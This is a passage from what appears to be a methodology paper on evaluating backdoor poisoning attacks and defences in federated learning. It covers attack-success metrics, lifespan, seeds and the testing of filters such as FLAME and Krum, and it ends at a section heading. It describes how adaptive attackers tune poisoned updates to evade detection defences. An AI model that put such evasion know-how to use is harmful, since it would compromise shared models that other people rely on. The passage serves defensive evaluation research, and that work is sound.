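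The clean model has to match the poisoned one in everything except the poisoning. Xu and colleagues train a "never-poisoned twin" with the same settings, schedule and seed. In a federated experiment, the twin would also use the same clients, data and client selections, but the compromised clients would train honestly.

BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues trained most of their twins with ten poisoned images. They accept a twin only if its ASR is below 5%. For one trigger, which blends a pattern into the whole image, ten poisoned images raised the ASR to between 11% and 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for a model that had never seen the trigger. A control should be trained without any poisoned data where the software allows it. The 5% limit is also unsuitable for optimised triggers, because a high ASR on a clean model is then the effect being studied.

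The evaluator must also decide which trigger to use on the twin. Reusing the trigger from the attacked run shows how often it works on an unpoisoned model. Optimising a new trigger against the twin, with the same computing time, shows what success rate the attacker could have reached without poisoning. This second rate may well be higher, because the new trigger is optimised for the model it is tested on.

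The baseline also affects measured lifespan. If a trigger still succeeds on 60% of inputs to a clean model, the ASR will never fall below a 50% threshold, even after the poisoned model has forgotten the backdoor. This could partly explain the maximum lifespans that BackFed recorded for IBA and A3FL. Measuring the final trigger's ASR on the clean and poisoned models throughout the follow-up period would show when the two rates converge and the effect of poisoning has gone.

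### Images that already belong to the target class

How much target-class images inflate the ASR depends on their share of the test set. If they make up a share $\pi$, and the model assigns a share $h$ of them to the target class when they carry the trigger, the inflated rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{included}} = \pi h + (1-\pi)\,\text{ASR}$$

On a balanced ten-class task, $\pi$ is 0.1. If the model recognises all the target-class images, the rates convert as follows:

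| Target-class images included | Excluded |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 40% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 44.4% |
| 90% | 88.9% |

A perfect classifier that ignores the trigger therefore scores 10% in the first column. A model that guesses at random scores 10% whether or not the evaluator excludes the target class. Excluding that class removes the automatic successes but leaves the model's ordinary mistakes, so the evaluator needs the clean baseline either way.

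The distortion is greatest when there are few classes. BackFed's clean model for classifying tweets as positive or negative was 72.7% accurate. If there were equal numbers of each and the model made mistakes equally often on both, it would label about 27% of negative tweets positive without any trigger. Including the positive tweets in the calculation would raise the success rate before poisoning to 50%.

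The number of classes isn't always clear from a dataset's name. In the A3FL paper, Zhang and colleagues describe FEMNIST as having ten classes, while Dao and colleagues list 62 for the same number of images. With equal class sizes, the automatic successes would be 10% for ten classes and 1.6% for 62.

Reviewers can check for exclusion by asking how many images the ASR covers, which for CIFAR-10 should be 9,000 of the 10,000 test images.

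### Tracing a number to the run behind it

Fixing a program doesn't correct the results it has already produced, so every number in a results table needs a link to the run that generated it. Lian and colleagues found inconsistent client counts or poisoning ratios in several of the studies they reviewed. They recorded the inconsistencies without trying to resolve them.

Without a record of each run, a discrepancy can be impossible to explain. Dao and colleagues write that the ASR of optimised triggers on FEMNIST peaks around 80% and falls to 60%, but the highest values in their table are 61.6% for A3FL and 98.1% for IBA. The text may describe runs with different settings, and readers could check this with a log.

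A later reviewer who has the model's prediction for every test image can remove the target class and recalculate the ASR. If only the ASR for each round survives, they can still recalculate the lifespan at another threshold. If only a single summary figure survives, they can do no more than copy it. Anyone who rebuilds a benchmark from old logs should mark the cells based only on summary figures, because finding an error in them requires a new run.

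The record should also identify whose code produced the result. *When Does Trust Help?* links each table and figure to one option in a single program. The paper also rebuilds a competing defence, P4P, from its published description because the original code wasn't public. This version did not work well in the new setting, and the paper does not claim to beat the original.

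## Measuring success and persistence over repeated runs

An evaluator who logs the ASR after every round of every run collects thousands of values, but a results table usually has room for only one or two per attack. To summarize the values, the evaluator has to choose which rounds to use, when to count the backdoor as gone and how to combine the runs. Each of these choices can change which attack looks strongest.

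### Reducing a curve to one number

The curve below is invented. Attackers take part in rounds 1 to 20, and only honest clients train in rounds 21 to 30.

| Rounds | ASR in each round (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 25, 30, 45, 50, 60 |
| 11 to 20 | 65, 70, 95, 60, 75, 80, 70, 75, 80, 60 |
| 21 to 30 | 65, 55, 45, 40, 55, 60, 45, 30, 35, 25 |

Common ways of summarising this curve give anything from 25% to 95%:

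| Summary | Rounds used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final round of training | 30 | 25% |
| Final round of the attack window | 20 | 60% |
| Peak | 13 | 95% |
| Mean over the attack window | 1 to 20 | 48.5% |
| Mean over the last tenth of the attack window | 19 and 20 | 70% |
| Mean over the last tenth of training | 28 to 30 | 30%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points |

The final-round ASR depends heavily on when the run stops. If this attack had ended one round earlier, its final ASR would have been 80% instead of 60%. The mean ASR over the whole window is low because it includes the slow start, although the ASR was at least 60% in each of the last 11 attack rounds.

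The peak comes from a single round, 15 points above any other, and a longer experiment is more likely to produce such a round by chance. Dao and colleagues report the peak as an upper bound on what an attack achieved in an experiment. In their CIFAR-10 tests with RobustLR, a rule that can reverse a parameter's change when too few clients agree on its direction, all five attacks peaked at 100%, but their mean ASRs over the last 30 attack rounds ranged from 2.8% to 64.5%. DBA, one of the five, never exceeded 77% under any other rule. A model that briefly assigned every image to the target class would also score 100%, so a peak should be reported with the clean accuracy from the same round.

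Averaging over the last rounds avoids most of these problems. Dao and colleagues average over the last 30 of 300 attack rounds, and Chen and colleagues over the last 10% of training. These averages measure the same thing only if the attackers stay active until training ends. Dao and colleagues' schedule has 300 attack rounds and then 300 follow-up rounds, so the last 10% of rounds would contain only honest training.

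Chen and colleagues also report how much the ASR varies over those rounds. If $n$ is the number of rounds in the last tenth, the two measures are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \text{ASR}_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\left(\text{ASR}_t - \mu\right)^2}$$

They call $\sigma$ a variance, but it is a standard deviation. Their printed formula also sums over one more round than it divides by. In a 100-round run, it adds up 11 rounds and divides by 10, so a constant ASR of 95% would come out as 104.5%. The error shrinks as runs get longer and may not be in their code, but anyone copying the formula should correct it.

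A large $\sigma$ can mean that the ASR fluctuates or that it steadily rises or falls, and readers need to see the curve to tell which. Because $\sigma$ measures variation between rounds of a single run, it can't serve as an error bar for variation between runs.

### Similar success, different persistence

Even a good summary of the attack window gives little information about how long the backdoor lasts afterwards. On CIFAR-10, the fixed patch had similar ASRs under FedAvg and the median rule, but its lifespan was 263 rounds under FedAvg and 6 under the median rule.

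The ASR seems to have moved much faster under the median, where it peaked at 90.9%, than under FedAvg, where it peaked at 70.5%, which may explain the gap. Dao and colleagues set the server's learning rate to 0.1 for the rules that use one. If that included FedAvg but not the median, the FedAvg model would have learned and forgotten the backdoor more slowly, and part of the gap would come from the learning rate rather than the averaging rule.

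### When a backdoor counts as gone

Lifespan sounds like a single measure, but papers count it in several ways. With a threshold of 50%, the invented curve gives four different answers:

| What the evaluator counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Rounds from the end of the window to the last round above the threshold | 6 |
| Rounds until the ASR first falls below the threshold | 3 |
| Rounds until the ASR falls below the threshold and stays there | 7 |
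| All follow-up rounds above the threshold | 4 |

The values 6 and 7 reflect the same measure, since the ASR settles below the threshold in the round after its last one above. Counting to the first fall below the threshold is much less robust and can understate persistence. In this curve, the ASR drops to 45% in round 23 but is back at 60% three rounds later, much like the backdoors that faded and recovered in the early CIFAR-10 experiments. Counting to the last round above the threshold can overstate persistence, because one late spike can add hundreds of rounds.

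*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), a benchmark for systems whose clients exchange models directly without a server, counts the rounds until the ASR first drops below the threshold. Dao and colleagues count the rounds for which the ASR "remains above" 50%, which could mean several things, though their results under RobustLR help to narrow it down. There, the EdgeCase attack had an average ASR of 2.8% over the last 30 attack rounds but still received a lifespan of 133 rounds. Counting to the first drop would almost certainly have given a number close to zero, so the ASR probably rose again after the attackers had left.

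Kaur and colleagues report two of these counts in their study of surveillance video. Under FedAvg, the sparse attacks' success rate took 120 rounds on average to settle below 25%, but spent 336 rounds above it, the figure given in the abstract. The two numbers can't both describe the same curve, because a success rate that stays below 25% after round 120 can spend at most 120 rounds above it. Smoothing the curves or averaging the five repeated runs before looking for the settling point might explain the difference, but they don't explain it in the paper.

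Their settling times also have a minimum of 20 rounds, which means the success rate had settled within the first measurement window. At a threshold of 50%, every configuration has a settling time of 20 rounds, although the sparse attacks spent only one to three rounds above that threshold.

A third measure in the same paper is the time until the success rate stops fluctuating, defined by its standard deviation over ten rounds. This can be useful for deciding when to measure the success rate, but it doesn't show whether the backdoor has gone, because a backdoor that works on 90% of inputs in every round also has a stable success rate.

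The lifespan formula that Vuillod and colleagues print gives the last round in which the ASR exceeds the threshold, without subtracting the end of the attack window:

$$\ell_x = \arg\max_t \left(\text{ASR}_t > x\right)$$

Taken literally, the definition of lifespan counts rounds from the start of training, but the reported results suggest different starting points. On CIFAR-10 with full fine-tuning, the reported lifespan is 90 rounds, with a 200-round attack window. Counted from the start, this would mean that the ASR dropped below 60% for good in round 90, while the attackers remained active for another 110 rounds. This is hard to believe, so the lifespan was probably counted from the end of the window. On EuroSat, however, the lifespan of "more than 1,500" comes from a 1,500-round run with only 1,300 rounds left after the window closed, which suggests counting from the start.

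The ambiguity affects how much the models' backdoor lifespans differ. On EuroSat, the printed lifespans are 330 rounds with full fine-tuning and 767 at rank 32, a ratio of 2.3. If these include the window, the backdoors lasted 130 and 567 rounds after it, a ratio of 4.4. The code is public, so anyone who wants to reuse these lifespans can rerun the experiment and count from round 200.

### Choosing the threshold

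The threshold can decide which attack appears to last longer. The table gives the number of follow-up rounds that Kaur and colleagues counted at or above each threshold under FedAvg, averaged over their five settings for the share of parameters the attacker could change:

| Threshold | Sparse attack | Continuous attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 rounds | 7.6 rounds |
| 40% | 14.8 rounds | 16.6 rounds |
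| 30% | 136.6 rounds | 120.6 rounds |
| 25% | 336.4 rounds | 301.0 rounds |

The continuous attack lasts longer at thresholds of 50% and 40%, and the sparse attack lasts longer at 30% and 25%. The counts rise steeply as the threshold falls because the success rate lingers between 20% and 30% and fluctuates by about 6 points. Only the badly lit videos among the 190 anomalous ones in the test set count, so classifying a few of them differently could move the success rate across a threshold.

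A high threshold can also hide persistence. In Dao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, EdgeCase's success rate never rose above 50.5% and was 46.6% at the end of the measurement window, so its lifespan at a 50% threshold is 0. The fixed patch ended at 58.2% and had a lifespan of 263 rounds. Dao and colleagues still conclude that EdgeCase is generally the more persistent of the two. On FEMNIST, it ended the window at 91.6% and lasted 198 rounds, compared with 48 for the fixed patch. EdgeCase's lifespan on CIFAR-10 is 0 because the attack was too weak to clear the threshold, so it isn't evidence that the model forgot the attack quickly.

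One remedy is a relative threshold, such as half the ASR at the end of the window. This measures how fast the model forgets, but it would also count a backdoor whose ASR fell from 10% to 6% as surviving. An absolute threshold is better for judging harm, though there is no special reason to set it at 50%. Someone trying to get banned images past a filter can try repeatedly. With an ASR of 10%, at least one of 20 images would get through about 88% of the time if the outcomes were independent. For an attack that must work on a single attempt, even a 50% threshold might be too low.

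An evaluator should therefore fix the thresholds before seeing any results, set them above the rate at which the trigger works on a clean model, and report results for at least two. Publishing the whole curve lets readers apply their own thresholds.

### Lifespans cut off by the end of the experiment

The main comparison by Dao and colleagues reports 80 lifespans, covering eight averaging rules, five attacks and two datasets. Seventeen of these are 299 rounds, the longest measurable in the follow-up period, so the true lifespans are at least that long. Fifteen of the 17 are for the IBA attack, which leaves almost no information about how the averaging rules affect its persistence. Another 24 lifespans are 0, which puts about half of the 80 at the minimum or maximum.

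Statisticians call a value like "at least 299" right-censored. Averaging it as if it were exact makes the backdoor look less durable than it is, and leaving it out is worse, because that removes the backdoors that last longest. At a threshold of 20%, the sparse attacks of Kaur and colleagues under FedAvg settled after 77, 88, 240 and 531 rounds in four settings and had not settled after 919 rounds in the fifth. Leaving out the fifth setting gives a mean of 234 rounds, and counting it as 919 gives 371, which is a lower bound. The median is 240 regardless of how long the fifth backdoor would have lasted.

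A median works if fewer than half the values are cut off. Researchers can also report the share of runs in which the backdoor is still above the threshold after, say, 50, 100 and 300 rounds. If some runs were followed for longer than others, the Kaplan–Meier method estimates this share by counting each run for as long as it was followed.

Lian and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the ASR 0, 25, 50 and 100 rounds after the window. This needs no threshold, and it would distinguish two attacks that both outlast the experiment but have faded by different amounts. It doesn't show when either attack would stop working. If that matters, the evaluator can save the final models and continue the follow-up only for the runs that were cut off.

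A backdoor can also return after it seems to have gone. An experiment that ends five rounds after the ASR last exceeded the threshold gives little assurance that the ASR would have stayed below it, so the evaluator should report how many rounds were run after that point.

### Repeating the run with different seeds

A run of 1,000 rounds is a single observation of the attack. The random seed determines which clients are compromised, what data they hold and when the server selects them. Under random participation, it therefore also changes the number of malicious updates the server receives, typically by about a quarter in a 30-round window. Measuring the ASR more often within the same run does not average out this variation between seeds.

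Reporting only the best run overstates an attack's typical success. According to Lian and colleagues, the paper on the SATA attack reports the best of three runs, an ASR of 86.7% after 100 honest rounds. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Lian and colleagues' own complete-trigger attack on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 11.5 points after the same number of rounds. For an attack that variable, reporting the best of three would add about 10 points on average.

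When the aim is to compare two attacks, pairing the seeds makes each run more informative. Both attacks then face the same honest clients, the same division of data and the same selections. If each attack's ASR has a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds and the two results have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of their difference is

$$s_{\text{difference}} = s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

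With $s = 10$ points and no pairing, the difference has a standard deviation of 14.1 points. If pairing produces a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points, and five paired seeds estimate the difference as precisely as 25 unpaired ones. Pairing is likely to help less when the attacks use different numbers of clients, because their results will be less correlated.

Setting the same seed at the start does not always keep the runs paired. If an attack that optimises its trigger draws extra random numbers from the generator that also selects clients, the two runs will have different clients from the next round on. Selecting the clients for every round before training starts prevents this.

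The paired experiments of Lian and colleagues are a good example to follow. For each comparison, they report the mean difference, the range over the five seeds, and the number of seeds for which the difference has the same sign as the mean. A reader can then see whether an average gain of 10 points came from five gains of about 10 or from one gain of 50.

They do not claim statistical significance, because the p-value for five agreeing seeds, $2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.0625$, is just above the usual limit of 0.05. A sixth agreeing seed would lower it to 0.031, so a sign test needs at least six seeds to reach significance. Agreement across many datasets and networks adds some confidence, but less than the same number of independent comparisons would.

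An evaluation should list which runs are missing from its results and why. In the main experiment, 490 of the 510 runs finished. If an attack makes training collapse, leaving out the collapsed runs would make the attack look stronger and less conspicuous than it is.

A single measurement of ASR can be unreliable, as research on vertical federated learning shows. In that setting, the parties hold different features of the same records, as a bank and a hospital might for the same people. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, tracked an attack called BAEVFL on a dataset of vehicles. Its ASR fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later. Depending on the epoch in which training stopped, an evaluator could have concluded from the same run that the attack worked or that it failed. Changing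 the seed added further variation.

This is one attack on one dataset, and the setting differs in an important way, since the malicious party takes part in every training step and adds the trigger itself when the model is in use. Because it takes part in every step, random selection of clients can't have caused the swings. Averaging over the last rounds and repeating the run address different kinds of variation, and Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and variance over both epochs and seeds.

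### When runs either succeed or fail

A mean describes a typical run only if the runs have similar results. Lian and colleagues found that split-trigger attacks often either take hold or fail. On MNIST with the small convolutional network, only three of the ten models trained on pieces of the trigger across both participation schemes reached an ASR of 80%. The mean ASR under random participation was 36.0%, which may not be close to the result of any single run.

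Suppose one attack reaches an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% in three runs out of ten and 3% in the other seven, while another reaches 31% every time. Both have a mean ASR of about 31%, but the first would give an attacker a reliable backdoor in three systems out of ten, while the second would give a mediocre one in all of them. The median would hide the first attack's successes, since it would be 3%. Reporting the share of runs that reached a stated ASR, together with the ASR in those runs, distinguishes the two attacks.

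Evaluators can easily miss an attack that succeeds only some of the time if they do only a few runs. An attack with a 30% success rate has a 17% chance of failing in all of five runs. At 95% confidence, five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, and 20 failures in 20 runs with a rate of up to 14%. This matters most when the evaluator wants to show that an attack does not work.

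Evaluators should compute each run's lifespan before combining the runs, because averaging the curves first can hide a backdoor that persists. If attack success stays at 90% throughout the follow-up in one run and at 0% in another, the averaged curve stays at 45%. Its lifespan at a 50% threshold is therefore zero, even though the backdoor in the first run never faded.

Averages over target classes can hide the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues report an average ASR of 33.33% for BAEVFL on the vehicle dataset, which has three classes. Complete success with one target class and complete failure with the other two would produce this average. On satellite images, almost all the attacks they tested did best when the target was the most common class. An experiment with only one target class can't reveal such differences, however many seeds it uses.

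### Differences between clients

A backdoor in a shared global model may not work equally well on every client's inputs. A trigger that makes the model label images as birds may work more often on cars than on ships, which makes it more dangerous to a client whose photographs are mostly of cars. Chen and colleagues pool the test data from all clients, so their single ASR hides this variation.

The differences can be larger when clients have their own models. In the default set-up of Bouchiha and colleagues, 20 clients, three of them compromised, start from different models, and each exchanges updates with ten neighbours. After every round, each client keeps half of its own model and takes the other half from its neighbours, so there is no single global model to test. The benchmark reports the highest ASR among the 17 honest clients and bases the lifespan on it.

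Averaging over clients is different from averaging over repeated runs, and it can hide large differences between clients. Lian and colleagues note that the results for CollaPois, one of the attacks they reviewed, are averages over clients. Lai, Liu and colleagues presented this attack in *A Client-Level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025). If a backdoor works on 10% of triggered inputs at 90 clients and on 95% at ten others, the average is 18.5% and the maximum is 95%. The average makes the problem look minor, and the maximum does not show how many clients are badly affected.

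The maximum success rate across clients can also stay above 50% for longer than any single client's rate does, because the most affected client can change from round to round. It is noisy too when clients have little test data. If the true rate were 10% at each of 100 clients and each had 20 triggered test images, at least one client would have a measured rate of 30% or more about two times in three.

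Evaluators can avoid most of this confusion by reporting the share of clients whose result exceeds a threshold, along with the average and the maximum. In a consortium of hospitals, they can simply list each hospital's result and the number of triggered test inputs it is based on.

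## Testing attacks against defences

Most of the results so far come from servers that average every update they receive, but a server can also try to limit or exclude malicious updates. Papers on attacks usually report how well the attack works against several such defences. These results are even easier to distort than results under plain FedAvg, because the evaluator has to set up the defence as well as the attack.

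Three kinds of defence matter here. Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a bound $C$, so an attacker gains nothing by enlarging an update beyond that point:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

Robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule less sensitive to extreme values. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

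Filtering defences remove whole updates that look suspicious and average the rest. FLAME, for example, groups updates that point in similar directions and discards those outside the largest group. It then clips the remaining updates and adds noise.

### How the attack schedule can reverse a verdict

Dao and colleagues tested the fixed patch on CIFAR-10 in a multi-shot attack with random participation and in a single-shot attack with enlarged updates. The table gives the ASR at the end of the attack window:

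| Server's rule | Multi-shot | Single-shot |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% |
| RobustLR | 11.3% | 0.0% |

An evaluator who ran only the single-shot attack would recommend the trimmed mean and reject Krum, while one who ran only the multi-shot attack would do the opposite.

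The trimmed mean stops the single-shot attack because it discards extreme values, which an enlarged update contains. In the multi-shot attack, the attackers poison only 20 of the 64 images in each batch and don't enlarge their updates. Most of their values fall within the range of the honest clients' values, so the trimmed mean keeps them round after round.

This doesn't explain why the trimmed mean did worse than no defence. The server learning rates may have differed, which could explain both this result and the backdoor's short lifespan under the median. The backdoor lasted only 20 rounds under the trimmed mean, which fits a model that learns and forgets quickly.

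Krum did well against the multi-shot attack because a round had only one attacker on average, and malicious updates have no effect when Krum selects an honest one. According to Dao and colleagues, Krum failed against the single-shot attack because the enlarged updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tends to select one of them. This explanation is probably incomplete, because Krum scores an update by its distance to most of the others. With ten clients in a round, about half would have to be attackers for Krum to favour the enlarged updates, and that many attackers should have defeated the trimmed mean too.

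The reversal for the trimmed mean is also the better supported of the two, because it appeared again on handwritten characters. The ASR there was 85.6% under the multi-shot attack and 0.5% under the single-shot attack. Krum stopped both attacks on that dataset.

The choice of trigger can matter as much as the schedule. In the multi-shot tests on handwriting, Krum held the fixed patch to 0.2%, but EdgeCase reached 96.5% and IBA 100%. Showing that a defence works therefore requires testing it under both schedules and against more than one kind of trigger.

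### Six pitfalls in papers on defences

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers that propose defences against poisoning and identifies six common pitfalls in their experiments. It grew out of a workshop paper, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (2023), which examined four parts of the experimental set-up in 50 papers. For the later version, the researchers also re-ran three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector (which flags clients whose updates don't follow predictably from their earlier ones) and FedRecover (which uses stored updates to repair a poisoned model).

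| Pitfall | How common | What the re-runs found |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% use only MNIST | With the trimmed mean, an attack cut accuracy from 98% to 96% on MNIST but from 82% to 66% on FEMNIST |
| Evenly divided data | About 50% | With the trimmed mean, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under attack was 80% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 59% at 0.1 |
| Slow training, with one step per client per round | About 40% | An attack cut MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% with slow training, but only from 98% to 96% with FedAvg |
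| Limited settings | Only 24% test cross-device systems | With over 300,000 clients, an attack on plain averaging had no effect when attackers made up less than 2% |
| Weak attacks | About 40% use only simple ones, such as random noise or flipped labels | FLDetector missed many attackers who knew how it worked |
| Only overall accuracy reported | 96% | When an attack cut FEMNIST accuracy to 66%, most clients had a lower accuracy than that |

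All the re-runs used untargeted attacks, so they don't show how much each pitfall would change an ASR. Other experiments suggest that at least the first two pitfalls also matter for backdoors. Lian and colleagues tested Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that keeps several updates), FLAME and FLTrust against four attackers who used a complete trigger. All three defences held the ASR below 3% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the ASR ranged from 9.4% to 27.7%.

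*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine filters against DBA. On CIFAR-10, FLAME blocked the attack at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, but at 0.1, where the data was more uneven, the ASR reached 91.9%. Uneven data makes honest updates differ more from one another, so a malicious one stands out less.

The pitfall of slow training may not carry over from untargeted attacks to backdoors. Fast training gives an untargeted attack less time to reduce a model's accuracy, but a backdoor tends to last longer in a model that is close to convergence.

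### What the server knows

Some defences need information that a real server may not have. Dao and colleagues turned Multi-Krum into a filter by giving it the number of malicious updates in each round, and it removed exactly that many. On CIFAR-10 it caught 83.0% of the fixed patch's malicious updates, and they judged it the best of the six filters they tested. Its false-alarm rate in rounds without attackers was 0.0%, but only because the server had set the number to remove to zero.

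A real server would have to guess how many attackers are in each round. In this set-up, the server draws one attacker per round on average. A filter that always removed one update would remove an honest client in the 33% of rounds with no attacker, and would miss at least one attacker in the 26% of rounds with two or more. Bouchiha and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by assuming that the defender doesn't know the share of malicious clients.

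Other defences assume that the server holds clean data. In FLTrust, the server trains its own update on this data and gives more weight to clients whose updates resemble it. Dao and colleagues rule out this assumption because they think it contradicts the privacy that federated learning promises. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows the server 2,000 clean images, fewer than the average client has, and compares it to one additional trusted client. The assumption is plausible for a hospital that runs the server and also treats patients, but less so for a company training on private messages.

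Clean data helps only if it resembles the clients' data. Ye and colleagues found that under uneven data FLTrust typically caught only about half of the attackers and left the ASR above 92%. Lian and colleagues gave the server just 100 clean images, and FLTrust reduced the complete trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 87.0% to 20.6%. But Lian and colleagues compromised 4% of clients, compared with Ye and colleagues' 30%, so the difference in results may have little to do with the clean data. Evaluators should report defences that need clean data separately from those that don't.

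### Warming up the defence

An evaluator also has to decide when to switch the defence on. Dao and colleagues took a model trained with FedAvg and trained it under each defence for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10 before starting the attack. They argue that robust averaging changes how the model learns, so the clients' updates need time to adjust. Without this warm-up, results from the early attack rounds would partly reflect the change in averaging rule.

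The warm-up is appropriate for testing a system that has used its defence for a long time. It may overstate how well a defence that learns from past rounds works, because it provides a history free of attackers. Without such a history, in the tests by Ye and colleagues, FLDetector offered no protection until it had collected several rounds of updates, and the ASR rose quickly in the meantime. The ASR then fell only slowly, so they judged FLDetector by the share of attackers it caught instead. That measure makes the defence look better than it would to a user, who is exposed to the backdoor for as long as it remains in the model.

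Nobody has measured how much a warm-up changes the results. An evaluator could find out by running the same attack with and without one.

### False alarms and lost accuracy

A filter can catch every attacker by rejecting every update, and BackdoorIndicator, which Dao and colleagues also tested, came close to doing this. Against DBA on CIFAR-10, it caught 100% of malicious updates and held the ASR to 2.1%, but only 13.7% of the updates it flagged were malicious, about the same as if it had flagged everyone. In rounds without attackers, it flagged 99.1% of the honest updates.

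The table compares the six filters without an attack. Dao and colleagues do not name the dataset, but the figures fit their CIFAR-10 results, in which the clean model was 74% accurate.

| Filter | Honest updates flagged | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 39.3% | 72.6% |
| DeepSight | 25.6% | 73.7% |
| RFLBAT | 7.7% | 70.7% |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.1% | 61.3% |
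| FLDetector | 5% | 74.1% |

A high false-alarm rate does not always come with a large loss of accuracy. FLAME flagged over a third of honest updates with little loss of accuracy, perhaps because the clients it excluded in one round could contribute in another. If a filter kept excluding the same unusual clients, the harm to them might not show in the overall accuracy. Dao and colleagues write that FLDetector harms the global model by removing too many honest clients, but FLDetector had the highest accuracy of the six.

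Robust averaging can reduce accuracy much more. Under the same conditions, models trained from scratch reached 74.8% accuracy on ordinary inputs with FedAvg, 70.8% with the trimmed mean, 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median. They reached only 27.9% with RobustLR and 10.2% with FoolsGold. Dao and colleagues conclude that only RobustLR and Krum partly resist the strongest attacks, but few operators would accept a model that is wrong on almost three quarters of ordinary inputs, as the RobustLR model was. The loss of accuracy may have been smaller in the attack tests, which started from a model already trained with FedAvg.

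Ye and colleagues count a defence as successful only if it brings the attack success rate (ASR) below 20% and lowers clean accuracy by no more than three points. They also found that several filters did better when the attackers poisoned more heavily, because the malicious updates then stood out more. Testing a filter only against heavy poisoning therefore favours the filter.

Even detection rates measured under similar conditions can differ widely. Three groups tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Against a split trigger, FLAME caught 35.6% of malicious updates in the tests by Dao and colleagues, who compromised 10% of clients, and 83.4% in those by Lian and colleagues, who compromised 4%. Ye and colleagues compromised 30% and also report a high rate. The number of attackers alone doesn't explain these results, because detection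 was lower at 10% than at either 4% or 30%.

Differences in code might affect the results. Lian and colleagues found that their first implementation passed batch-normalisation statistics (running averages that some networks store alongside their weights) through the defences. This broke their CIFAR-10 defence runs, and they had to repeat all of them.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Testing a defence against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it shows only whether the defence stops that attack. But defences are public, so an attacker can run a copy of one and adjust the attack before using it. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the server's averaging rule, so the low attack success rates in their tests may not hold against an attacker who does.

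Khan and colleagues' test of FLDetector shows how much attackers can gain by adapting to a defence. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector classified every client correctly when the attackers ignored it. When they adapted to it, it missed 30% to 100% of them, depending on the settings, and wrongly flagged up to 62% of honest clients. On FEMNIST it missed every adaptive attacker, but it had also failed there against attackers who ignored it. Comparing adaptive attackers with unaware ones separates the effect of adapting from a weakness the defence already had.

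Fenaux and colleagues tested 13 defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and broke all of them with at most four compromised clients out of 20. They argue that detection and robust averaging work best against updates that differ greatly from honest ones, while methods that repair the model afterwards work best against small differences, so a defence of only one kind is weak against some attacks. Their best combinations of the two kinds withstood every attack they tried.

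These tests are a worst case because the attacker sees all the honest updates before sending its own. A defence that fails under these conditions might still stop a more limited attacker. Other tests are milder. For example, *When Does Trust Help?* also includes a defence-aware attacker, but acknowledges that this attacker is weaker than some recent ones.

An evaluation should therefore include both an attacker who is unaware of the defence and one who is aware of it, and state what the aware attacker knows. It should also report how much effort went into adapting the attack. If researchers spend far more time tuning their defence than trying to break it, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the defence works.

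### Testing the pieces of a split trigger

A defence can also appear to work because the evaluator tests the wrong trigger. Single pieces of a split trigger often activate the backdoor on their own, so a repair that removes the model's response to the whole trigger could leave it responding to one of the pieces. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers with a DBA baseline, and none of them tested for this.

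The extra test is cheap because it needs no further training. A trigger with four pieces has 15 possible combinations, counting single pieces and the whole. The evaluator measures the ASR for each combination $S$ on the defended model and reports the highest:

$$\text{remaining ASR} = \max_{S} \text{ASR}(S)$$

Lian and colleagues ran such a test on CIFAR-10 models with three repair methods, each using 100 clean images. Two of them, fine-tuning alone and pruning followed by fine-tuning, left the backdoors in place. The third, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. It reduced the whole trigger's ASR to between 12% and 58%, but also lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. The individual pieces of the trigger became weaker too, and every model that stopped responding to the whole trigger also stopped responding to any single piece.

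The feared failure did not occur in these tests, but they covered only one configuration of each repair method. The position of the trigger pieces did matter. With the pieces in the four corners of the image, the split trigger had an ASR of 58.4% after Neural Cleanse, compared with 35.4% for a complete trigger in the same layout. Before the repair, the split trigger was only 7.1 points ahead. An evaluator who tested only DBA's usual layout, with the pieces close together, would have missed this difference.

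## What an evaluation should run and report

The choices described so far depend on one another, so an evaluator should make them in a fixed order. For example, the length of the follow-up period depends on whether the real system keeps training, and the evaluator can't tune the attackers fairly before deciding how the honest clients train.

### A protocol in order

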